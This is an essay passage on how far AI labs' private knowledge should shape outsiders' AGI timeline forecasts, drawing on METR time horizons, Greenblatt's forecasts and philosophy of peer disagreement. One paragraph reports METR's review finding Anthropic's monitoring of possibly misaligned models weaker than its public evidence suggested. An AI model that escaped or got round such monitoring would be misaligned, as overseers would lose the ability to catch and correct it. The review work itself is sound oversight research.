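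The definition seems to have become easier to meet. In March 2026, *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) described the planned system as an "autonomous AI research intern". OpenAI's figures suggest that its agents were not very autonomous. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours, which are much shorter than a few days. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* noted that the 3.1 figure measures how much work the company hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. FutureSearch (2026), a forecasting service, gave a 43% chance that the announcement satisfied a stricter milestone that included the word "autonomous".

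This target is a weaker test than a prediction about something OpenAI doesn't control, because OpenAI set it, chose how much to spend on it, defined success and judged the result. Still, Altman had said that OpenAI might fail completely, and eleven months later it had a system that at least came close to the description. An outsider has some reason to take the company's March 2028 target seriously, while expecting it to soften the wording again.

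### An outsider's predictions from public trends

Greenblatt's November 2025 analysis for Redwood Research is unusually easy to score because he wrote down what he expected in 2026 and what Anthropic ought to expect. He worked out Anthropic's expectations backwards from powerful AI in March 2027, compressing the schedule of *AI 2027*, a published scenario of very fast progress, into about 60% of the time. Anthropic had not published such a forecast itself, so any errors in this one may be Greenblatt's rather than the company's.

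Greenblatt's own path relied mostly on METR's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person needs for the software tasks that an AI system completes half the time. In the comments under his post, he said he expected the time horizon to double about every 5.5 months, though he thought somewhat faster growth was quite likely. He said the path to powerful AI by early 2027 needed each doubling to take less than a month.

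| | Greenblatt's expectation | Path derived from Anthropic's prediction | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for task length to double | 5.5 months | Under 1 month | About 3 to 4.5 months, on estimates from early 2026 |
| Speed-up of research engineers | 1.75 times by December 2026 | Almost 3 times by June, 5 times by September | About 1.7 times by mid-2026, for all research labour |
| Tasks that AI usually completes inside a lab | Nearly a day's work by December 2026 | Two weeks' work by June, many months' by September | At OpenAI, people stepped in on over half of successful 4-to-8-hour tasks |
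| Full automation of AI research | 15% chance by the start of 2029 | February 2027 | OpenAI is aiming for March 2028 |

AI progressed faster than Greenblatt predicted. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that METR's trend implied a time horizon of 16 hours by the end of 2026, and that Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours in February. Two months later, Claude Mythos Preview completed two of three AI research tasks that would each take an expert more than 40 hours. *METR Time Horizons* put the doubling time for 2024 and 2025 at 3.5 months. At that pace, task length grows almost elevenfold in a year, compared with about four-and-a-half-fold at the pace Greenblatt predicted.

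Other outsiders also underestimated AI progress. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, reported in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that two of its forecasters had cut their estimates of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5. The forum post *I underestimated AI capabilities again* abandoned a forecast for the whole of 2026 after a model released in February solved, at least some of the time, 14 of 19 tasks longer than eight hours.

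The insiders' path was wrong by much more, since doubling every month would multiply task length by about 4,000 in a year. Greenblatt's estimate of a 1.7-times speed-up, which AI Futures Project cites, put the labs roughly half a year ahead of his own schedule by mid-2026 and a few months behind the faster one, which was about to move further ahead. He is assessing his own forecast here, and his estimate is far below the fourfold figure from Anthropic's staff, discussed earlier. But OpenAI's September figures don't resemble the faster path at all, which had AI doing the job of a junior research engineer with only a little management by then.

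Even the faster path was too slow for huge software projects that are easy to check, such as rewriting a compiler from scratch. On that path, AI would complete them in October or November 2026, but Greenblatt saw AI do something close to it by March that year. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he described experiments in which AI did what looked like three to twelve months of useful work on a single project, though with bugs and poor code. He had expected the time horizon on such tasks to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks, and now thought it was about 20 times as long.

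AI can write its own tests for these projects and keep correcting its mistakes. Most AI research isn't like that, because experiments are expensive and someone has to judge which ideas are worth testing. Greenblatt found that AI's judgement was improving much more slowly than its ability to work alone. So his trend line was too low for work that AI can test itself, while the faster path assumed that AI would improve just as quickly at other research.

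A reader had commented that Greenblatt's doubling time was too long. The reader's evidence included the gold-medal standard that unreleased OpenAI and Google models had reached at the Mathematical Olympiad, which fitted a doubling time of about 3.5 months. Altman had also said he expected models to move from tasks of several hours to tasks of several days in 2026. The claim was about the coming year and in units that anyone could check, and on this point an outsider who listened to insiders did better than one who extended the public trend.

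Greenblatt has also revised his forecast in both directions. At the start of 2025 he gave a 25% chance that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029. He cut this to 15% in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), and by spring 2026 he had raised it to a little below 30%. Each change may have been reasonable at the time, but someone who ignored the news for a year and kept the original estimate would have had almost the same forecast as he did.

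Some of the evidence for his last change was private, including results on computer hacking that he didn't describe and work that METR and the research group Epoch AI were about to publish. He also cited several public models in a row that had beaten his expectations, so it isn't possible to say how much the unpublished results contributed. The unpublished results supported the same change as the public ones and gave him a short head start.

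His 6% for powerful AI by early 2027 can't be scored until July 2027. If powerful AI doesn't arrive by the deadline, the result will only weakly favour his forecast. That outcome has a 94% probability under his forecast and a 50% probability under a forecast of 50%, so it favours his by a factor of only about 1.9. If Anthropic really meant 25%, the factor is 1.25. If powerful AI does arrive in time, the result will favour a forecast of 50% over his by a factor of more than 8. Outsiders have already learned more from the month-by-month paths than they will from a single missed deadline.

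### Bets on model releases

Around the end of 2025, The Information reported that companies were scrambling to stop employees from using confidential information to bet on prediction markets. Bets on OpenAI's latest model had reached nearly $10 million.

Private knowledge can be close to decisive in these markets because the company decides the launch date, and an employee who has seen the plan knows it almost for certain. AGI is different because no lab can schedule it. The same markets gave OpenAI an 11% to 15% chance of announcing AGI in the following year, so an employee with overwhelming evidence that it would do so could have made seven to nine times the stake.

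The low price is mild evidence that no well-informed bettor expected such an announcement. The evidence would be stronger if insiders were free to bet, but their employers were trying to prevent it, and anyone at OpenAI who expected AGI soon might make more money by keeping their shares than by betting. The contract also depended on what OpenAI announced, and a company might build AGI without saying so, or announce it using a generous definition.

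### What outside reviewers learn

The jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview in April 2026 is an example of a secret that bears directly on timelines. Anthropic combines many benchmarks into a single score for each model, and these scores had been rising along a straight line. With Mythos Preview, the line became 1.86 to 4.28 times as steep, depending on which earlier model marks the change. Forecasting AI Futures estimated that if this faster pace lasted, the time horizon might double every month instead of every three months.

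Whether the faster progress would last depended on what had caused the jump with Mythos Preview. If AI had done much of the research behind it, a better model would speed up the next round of research, and progress might keep accelerating. If people had made a discovery, or Anthropic had simply trained a larger model, the jump might not be repeated. Anthropic said the gains it could identify came from human research. It called its interviews with the staff involved its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it was "least able to substantiate publicly", because the details were sensitive. It shared more details with outside reviewers, but everyone else had to take its word or wait for more models. The next model, Opus 4.7, returned to the earlier trend, but Anthropic announced it only nine days after Mythos Preview, too soon for Mythos Preview to have helped much with it.

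In METR's review of Anthropic's Risk Report in October 2026, confidential material changed METR's view of one safeguard but not its overall conclusion. The section under review argued that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR's best guess was still that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. The withheld examples made Anthropic look worse, so outsiders can't assume that what a lab withholds would support what it says.

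More outsiders may soon see such material. In September 2026 Amodei proposed that frontier labs give independent evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, badges and company laptops. Anthropic and OpenAI committed to it, according to *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026). Nadella said Microsoft liked the idea. Musk had earlier suggested that rival labs review each other's new models for a week or two before release, which would also make the labs' information more equal.

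The evaluators' access could improve the evidence about private knowledge, although their job is to monitor safety and nobody has promised that they will publish timelines. They will arrive without years of loyalty to the company or, presumably, any shares in it, and will then see much of what its employees see. If they forecast the arrival of AGI on their first day and again a few months later, the difference would show how much a lab's secrets and contact with its staff can change an outsider's forecast.

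## What private knowledge is worth when its holders disagree

A lab's secrets can improve the decisions of people who know them, bring those people closer to agreement, and inform outsiders through what insiders say. Disagreement among insiders is direct evidence only about whether the secrets bring people closer to agreement. Anyone who concludes from it that private knowledge is of little use needs a separate argument that the secrets do little to improve decisions or inform outsiders.

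### One report and three readers

Suppose an outsider gives AGI by 2030 a 50% chance and must decide whether to prepare for it, perhaps by retraining for a different career. If she prepares, she gains 10 units if AGI arrives by then and loses 6 if it doesn't. If she does nothing, she gains and loses nothing. Preparing gains her 2 units on average (half of 10 minus half of 6), so she should prepare.

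Now suppose a lab lets her read a confidential report that has a 70% chance of pointing to the right answer. If it points to early AGI, her probability of early AGI rises to 70%, and preparing gains her 5.2 on average. If it points to late AGI, that probability falls to 30%, and preparing would lose her 1.2 on average, so she does nothing. The two results are equally likely, so her expected gain is half of 5.2, or 2.6, which is 0.6 more than without the report. A report that was always right would have added 3.

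The believer, who puts the probability of early AGI at 80%, and the sceptic, who puts it at about 5% (odds of 1 to 20), read the same report. Its Bayes factor is 70 divided by 30, or about 2.3. If the report points to early AGI, the believer rises to 90% and the sceptic to about 10%, which leaves them slightly further apart.

The report would be worth nothing to the believer or the sceptic if they faced the outsider's decision, because it wouldn't change what either of them did. Preparing is worthwhile for anyone whose probability is above 37.5%. The believer would still be at 63% after an unfavourable report, so she would prepare anyway, and the sceptic would not prepare even after a favourable one. The report would change the decision only for readers who start between about 20% and 58%. To change the sceptic's decision, a report would have to be right more than 92% of the time.

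The report would be useful to an outsider watching these two insiders because, unlike them, she is undecided. She might still conclude that it was useless, because it didn't change their decisions or their dispute.

### When more information helps

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that a coherent decision-maker always prefers collecting free evidence to ignoring it. *Janina Hosiasson and the value of evidence* (2024) traces the idea back to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson. Good's proof is that whatever the evidence turns out to be, the decision-maker can still choose what she would have chosen without it, so she never expects to do worse by collecting it. She expects to do better if there is any chance that the evidence will change her choice.

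Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the general conclusion "clearly false" and examines the proof's assumptions. For a lab's secrets, I think the most doubtful assumption is that people interpret the evidence correctly. Suppose the outsider's report is a rumour unrelated to the truth, but she trusts it as if it were right 70% of the time. She will fail to prepare half the time, and her position will be worth 1, down from 2 before she heard the rumour.

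Even an accurate report can lose its value as people pass it on. David Blackwell proved in 1951 that one source is at least as good as another for every decision exactly when adding random errors to the first can reproduce the second. Gossip adds such errors. If an employee describes the 70% report to the outsider but gets its conclusion backwards one time in five, she hears the right conclusion 62% of the time. After bad news, her probability is 38%, just high enough that she still prepares. The gossip is evidence, but it is worth nothing to her because she prepares whichever conclusion she hears.

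Blackwell's theorem doesn't rank every pair of sources. One lab's chip orders are not a garbled version of another lab's training results, so which is more valuable depends on the decision being made. Someone planning a power station would probably find the chip orders more useful.

The 0.6 also overstates the value of private access if the lab will publish the report anyway. Suppose publication is 2.5 months away, the length of Shlegeris's crystal-ball estimate, and waiting for it would reduce the benefit of preparing from 10 to 9.5. Waiting would be worth about 2.4, so reading the report early would gain the outsider less than 0.2. For a more urgent decision, such as whether to repair software before the release of a model that can find its weaknesses, the delay might remove most of the benefit.

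### What reaches outsiders through testimony

If the outsider asks the two insiders for advice, the believer will tell her to prepare and the sceptic will tell her not to bother, whatever the report contained. Their advice therefore gives her none of the report's value.

The outsider would learn more from exact probabilities. The believer would say 90% after a favourable report and 63% after an unfavourable one, so anyone who knew the believer's usual opinion could work out which report she had read. The outsider would learn even more if an insider told her which way the report pointed and how strongly. She could then apply the Bayes factor of 2.3 to her own even odds and gain the full 0.6.

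Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, notes that we can defer to a weather forecaster because she has more information than we do, because she interprets it well, or both. A drunk forecaster may have plenty of information but interpret it badly. If she is sober but doesn't know that we have been seeding the clouds, we should believe what she would believe if we told her. Elga calls an adviser we treat this way a *guru*.

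When insiders have seen the same results and still disagree, outsiders have some reason to doubt the insiders' judgement but no new reason to doubt their information. Outsiders should therefore give less weight to the insiders' conclusions and try harder to get the evidence.

### What insiders should do about each other

After the private result with a Bayes factor of 5, the believer was at 95% and the sceptic at 20%. Philosophers disagree about what two such people should do when they learn of each other's opinions.

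On the *equal-weight view*, the believer and the sceptic should each give the other's opinion as much weight as their own. In David Christensen's best-known example, two friends who have been equally good at mental arithmetic work out each person's share of a restaurant bill. One gets $43 and the other gets $45. Christensen thinks each should become about as confident in the other's answer as in their own. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018), philosophers typically take equal weight to mean splitting the difference, which would put both the believer and the sceptic at about 58%.

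Elga defends the equal-weight view with the example of a horse race. Two friends who think they are equally good judges watch the finish, and each becomes confident that a different horse won. Suppose it were reasonable for one of them to be 70% sure she was right each time they disagreed. After 100 disagreements, she would expect to have been right about 70 times and would be almost certain that she was the better judge, without anyone having told her the result of any race. Elga considers this absurd and concludes that each friend should think the two of them equally likely to be right.

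Elga recommends averaging only in some cases. On his account, your confidence that you are right should match how likely you would have thought this before working through the question, given the circumstances of the disagreement. If a friend's answer to the restaurant sum were $280 when yours was $28, hers would strike you as insane, which is usually evidence that you are right. But if your answer strikes her as equally insane, and each of you has been wrong in half of such cases, neither of you is more likely to be right.

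*AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports that LeCun also called Amodei "crazy" in his interview about AI's dangers. On Elga's account, this reaction should raise LeCun's confidence only if such reactions have been a good guide to other people's mistakes.

Real insiders would struggle to apply this test. The believer has to judge the sceptic's reliability without relying on her own reasoning about AGI, but the two also disagree about coding, test scores and reinforcement learning, and once she sets all that aside, she has little left to judge him by. AGI will arrive only once, but their records of forecasting the next model's performance would help, because those forecasts form a series like the races in Elga's example.

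An insider might also refuse to compromise because she has private evidence. Peter van Inwagen has defended standing firm on the ground that one may have an insight or evidence that the other person lacks. In reply, Richard Feldman imagines two people with equally good eyesight looking out of the same window. One seems to see the dean in the quad, and the other sees nobody. Neither can share their visual experience, but Feldman thinks both should become much less confident, since each knows that the other has private evidence too. Amodei and Hassabis are in much the same position. Each knows that the other has unpublished results he hasn't seen, so having private evidence doesn't by itself entitle either of them to ignore the other's view.

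Kelly (2010), in *Peer disagreement and higher‐order evidence*, rejects the equal-weight view because it takes no account of what the original evidence supports. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 20%, but two colleagues have misread it and arrived at 70% and 90%. On the equal-weight view, it is reasonable for both to split the difference and believe 80%, merely because of what they already thought. Colleagues could easily share such a misreading at a lab where people with short timelines hire one another.

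On Kelly's *total-evidence view*, people should respond to the original evidence as well as to the spread of opinion. If the evidence supports about 90%, the believer should come down a little from 95% and the sceptic should rise a long way from 20%. If it supports 25%, the believer should move much further than the sceptic. I find this more plausible than automatic compromise, but it gives them little practical help, because each thinks the evidence is on their side. An outsider who can't see the private evidence has to rely mostly on opinions, though she can still judge the public evidence for herself.

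Kelly had earlier argued that treating a peer's opinion as extra evidence counts the same facts twice, since the opinion only reflects evidence that both people already have. An outsider who hasn't seen a secret report can treat the opinion of one insider who has read it as extra evidence without counting anything twice. But if she hears the same conclusion from two insiders who read the same report and treats them as independent witnesses, she counts the report twice.

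### Whether both can be reasonable

Feldman and Roger White think that a body of evidence supports only one attitude to a claim, a view called the *uniqueness thesis*. White argues that if the evidence allowed someone to believe either side, she would do no worse by taking a pill that gave her one of the two beliefs at random than by thinking the matter through. *Permissivists* think that reasonable people can start with different priors or standards and reach different conclusions from the same evidence. They can reply that a person who reasons from her own standards expects them to lead her to the truth, but has no reason to expect that of a pill.

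If the uniqueness thesis is true, at least one of the two insiders has made a mistake. Each should treat the other's opinion as a sign that the mistake may be their own.

If permissivists are right, the sceptic and the believer may disagree without either having made a mistake. The sceptic could have predicted the believer's new figure from her old one, so hearing the new figure gives him no further evidence about AGI. He might still wonder whether his prior was a good one, which is the question Hanson raised, but the private result doesn't answer that.

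If an outsider thinks at least one insider has made a mistake and can't tell which, a compromise such as 58% is sensible. But if the insiders differ only in their priors, she can ignore their conclusions and apply the Bayes factor of 5 to her own even odds, which gives her a probability of 83%.

### Combining 95% and 20%

Jehle and Fitelson's *What Is the “Equal Weight View”?* (2009) discusses how hard it is to turn equal weight into a precise rule. If one insider gives odds of 20 to 1 and the other gives 1 to 4, averaging their probabilities gives 58%. Taking the geometric mean of their odds treats them just as equally, but gives √(20 × 1/4), or about 2.2 to 1, which is a probability of 69%.

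The methods also respond differently to shared evidence. Before the private result, the average was 42% and the geometric mean gave 31%. The result multiplied both insiders' odds by 5. The pooled odds from the geometric mean also rose by a factor of 5, but the odds implied by the plain average rose by a factor of only 1.8. Someone who tracked the insiders' average forecast would therefore have underestimated the strength of the evidence the insiders had just seen.

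The choice of method doesn't affect the outsider's decision, because both figures are well above 37.5%, the threshold above which preparing is the better choice. If the loss from preparing unnecessarily were 18 units instead of 6, the threshold would rise to 64%. She would then prepare if she used the geometric mean but not if she used the average.

In some cases the right figure is more extreme than either method gives. In the intelligence tournament, the most accurate method pushed the combined forecast closer to 0% or 100%, which forecasters call *extremising*. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2014) explains when this helps. Suppose someone picks a coin at random from a basket containing a fair coin and a two-headed one. Two forecasters each see a toss land heads, and each correctly gives a two-thirds probability that the coin has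 two heads. The combined probability is still two-thirds if they saw the same toss, but four-fifths if they saw different tosses.

Forecasters can give the same answers whether they share evidence or hold separate pieces of it, so the answers alone don't show how far to extremise, or move the average forecast closer to 0% or 100%. Satopää and colleagues recommend averaging when people work closely together, and more extreme methods when people have studied separate sources. Colleagues at one lab who have read the same internal results are a clear case for averaging. If they differ only because some of them misjudged those results, averaging cancels part of the error, while extremising would count the same results more than once.

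The heads of different labs have some separate evidence, so it might be right to extremise their combined forecast a little, but this would be easy to overdo. Suppose five lab leaders start at even odds and all reach 70%. If each relied on separate evidence, the combined probability would be almost 99%. If all five relied on the same public trend, it would be 70%, and an outsider who had already taken that trend into account shouldn't change her forecast.

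Satopää and colleagues assume that forecasters share a prior and differ only because they use different information. This almost certainly isn't true of LeCun and Amodei. For simplicity, their main model also sets the prior at 50%, which is why the model pushes forecasts away from 50%.

Neyman and Roughgarden considered other priors in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021), which became a chapter of Neyman's thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024). Their method averages the experts' forecasts, then moves the average away from the prior. They proved that this improves the guaranteed accuracy when each additional expert's information adds less than the last. They also proved that no method can guarantee much without some condition of this kind.

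The starting point matters for early AGI dates, which many people would initially think unlikely. Suppose two insiders share a prior of 10%, and each says 30% after seeing separate evidence. Combining their evidence properly gives 62%, because both found reasons to raise their estimates. Pushing their estimate away from 50% would instead give a figure below 30%.

An outsider who starts at even odds, as in the table, and hears only "95%" and "20%" could therefore be right to settle on almost any probability above 50%, depending on what produced those figures.

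| Why the insiders are at 95% and 20% | Where the outsider should end up |
|---|---|
| They share her prior and the same evidence, but judge it with random errors | About 58% to 69% |
| They share her prior and have separate evidence | 83% |
| They have different priors and share evidence with a Bayes factor of 5 | 83% |
| They have different priors and share evidence with a Bayes factor of 500 | 99.8% |
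| They have different priors and no useful evidence | 50% |

She can narrow this down by asking insiders where they started and what they have seen. She can also assess the insiders themselves. The philosopher Alvin Goldman listed five things a novice can use to choose between experts: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, what third parties think of their expertise, their interests and biases, and their track records. Here the other experts disagree too, and insiders may be unable to show the results behind their arguments. Track records on short-term questions therefore seem the most useful of the five.

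### How forecasts changed during 2026

We can learn things from a change in someone's forecast that we can't learn from the forecast alone, because the change in their odds reflects only what they learned in between and how they interpreted it, not their prior.

Hassabis moved towards Amodei during 2026, though how far depends on which of his statements we start from. At their joint session in Davos in January, the moderator asked about his 50% chance of AGI by the end of the decade, and he said he was "still on the same kind of timeline", according to the World Economic Forum's transcript. In April he thought AGI very likely within five years, according to 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026). In May he told a Stanford audience that it would arrive in about 2030, plus or minus a year, in a conversation that McDowell (2026) published.

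The shift of three to seven years described earlier starts from the five-to-ten-year range he also gave at Davos. If we measure instead from his even-odds date, the end of 2030, to the middle of his October range of two to three years, his forecast moved by a little under two years. At that pace, 2.5 months of news would move it by about six months, which makes even a two-year gap between lab leaders harder to explain by secrets.

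Part of any change in "years away" also comes from the passage of time. A person who expected AGI at the end of 2030 would have called it five years away in January and about four in October, even if they had learned nothing in between.

Hassabis's change is still informative because he and Amodei largely agreed on what evidence to look for. At Davos, Amodei said that their difference came down to how fast AI could "close the loop" on coding, meaning that models write the code and do the research for the next models. Both named AI systems that build AI systems as the main thing to watch over the following year. Amodei's forecast changed little during 2026, which suggests that events went roughly as he had expected, while Hassabis found them moving faster than he had expected. I know of no lab leader whose forecast moved as far in the other direction. Their positions in January might have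 reflected little more than their priors, but priors alone don't explain why Hassabis changed his forecast in the direction he did.

LeCun's position in 2026 shows the limits of this reasoning. In July he was still calling LLMs a dead end (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). In October he said in Seoul that AI mostly replays knowledge people have already accumulated, except in mathematics and software development (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). He still thought robots would need an entirely new kind of system.

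LeCun recognised AI's progress in mathematics and coding, where it had been most striking, but thought it revealed little about the rest of intelligence. He seems to give that progress a Bayes factor near 1, so the fact that he didn't change his timeline doesn't show that the year's evidence was weak.

Even the movement that did occur is weak evidence about private knowledge, because so much happened in public during the same months. At Stanford, Hassabis explained his confidence by pointing to agents and tool use, which he said had become "genuinely useful in people's workflows". His audience could use those products too. He also said the public could get roughly what the frontier labs had after a delay of "just a few months".

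Comparing insiders with outsiders over the same period should help separate public from private evidence. Outsiders shortened their timelines too. Between November 2025 and spring 2026, for example, Greenblatt's odds on fully automated AI research by the start of 2029 rose by a factor of about 2.4, though some of his evidence was private.

The total change in each group's timelines is a poor test of private knowledge, though. If insiders are always 2.5 months ahead, they still learn nine months' worth of news over nine months, just as outsiders do, and most of it is the same news. The clearest sign of private knowledge would be insiders changing their timelines before outsiders do.

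Hassabis doesn't seem to have changed his forecast before outsiders changed theirs. He reaffirmed his timeline in January, and several outside forecasters shortened theirs between February and April. His own forecast may have begun to change by April, but the clearest change came after May. This is weak evidence that his private knowledge gave him little advance warning about AGI. It is weak because he may have changed his mind before he said so, and Google may not have had results as strong as the ones Anthropic published that spring. He might also have been responding to other lab leaders' forecasts, in which case the leaders' views could converge without any new evidence about AI.

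His remark that he was "updating nearer and nearer" raises a further problem, because a forecaster who expects the next revision to bring the date closer should make that revision now. Several revisions in the same direction can happen by chance, or because one surprise follows another. But if an insider's date keeps moving predictably, he is probably reacting too slowly, and an outsider could improve on his forecast by moving it a little further the same way.

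### The next model and the next decade

Knowing the news a few months early should help much more with a forecast about the next model than with one about the next decade. Suppose each month's surprises are about the same size and independent of other months' surprises. If we measure uncertainty by variance (the average squared error), as the table does, someone who already knows the next 2.5 months of news has removed half the uncertainty from a five-month forecast but very little from a ten-year one.

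| How far ahead the forecast looks | Uncertainty that a 2.5-month lead removes | Reduction in the typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 50% | 29% |
| 3 years | 7% | 4% |
| 10 years | 2% | 1% |

This fits the success of Altman's one-year forecast of how long a task models could manage. The same calculation suggests that an outsider should listen to lab staff about next year's models, but give their knowledge of those models very little extra weight when estimating the chance of AGI by 2036.

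The strongest objection is that surprises may not be independent from month to month. If AI is about to automate AI research, the next few models could determine what happens over the following decade. Suppose an outsider gives even odds to two possibilities: AI takes over most AI research within a year and AGI soon follows, or obstacles delay AGI until the 2040s. A lab then privately finds that its model can run a long research programme without help, a result that is 20 times more likely under the first possibility. If she learned of this result, she would raise her probability of the first possibility to 95% and bring her AGI forecast forward by more than a decade.

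If AI made research four times as fast, a 2.5-month lead in private knowledge would represent as much progress as ten months of research does now. Shlegeris thinks the lead might also lengthen.

I think this objection is right about what private knowledge could become, but the insiders don't agree that one early result would be so clear. Amodei said at Davos that AI can't speed up every part of the loop, because labs still have to wait for chips and for training to finish. Hassabis thought fully closing the loop might require AGI itself in fields where people can't check answers quickly or where experiments need physical equipment. He expected labs to need other breakthroughs if self-improvement didn't deliver enough on its own.

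A private result about automated research could settle much of the dispute between Amodei and Hassabis, since both have said it is the evidence that matters. It would probably do much less to persuade LeCun, who already accepts that AI can do mathematics and write software but doesn't think the rest of intelligence will follow.
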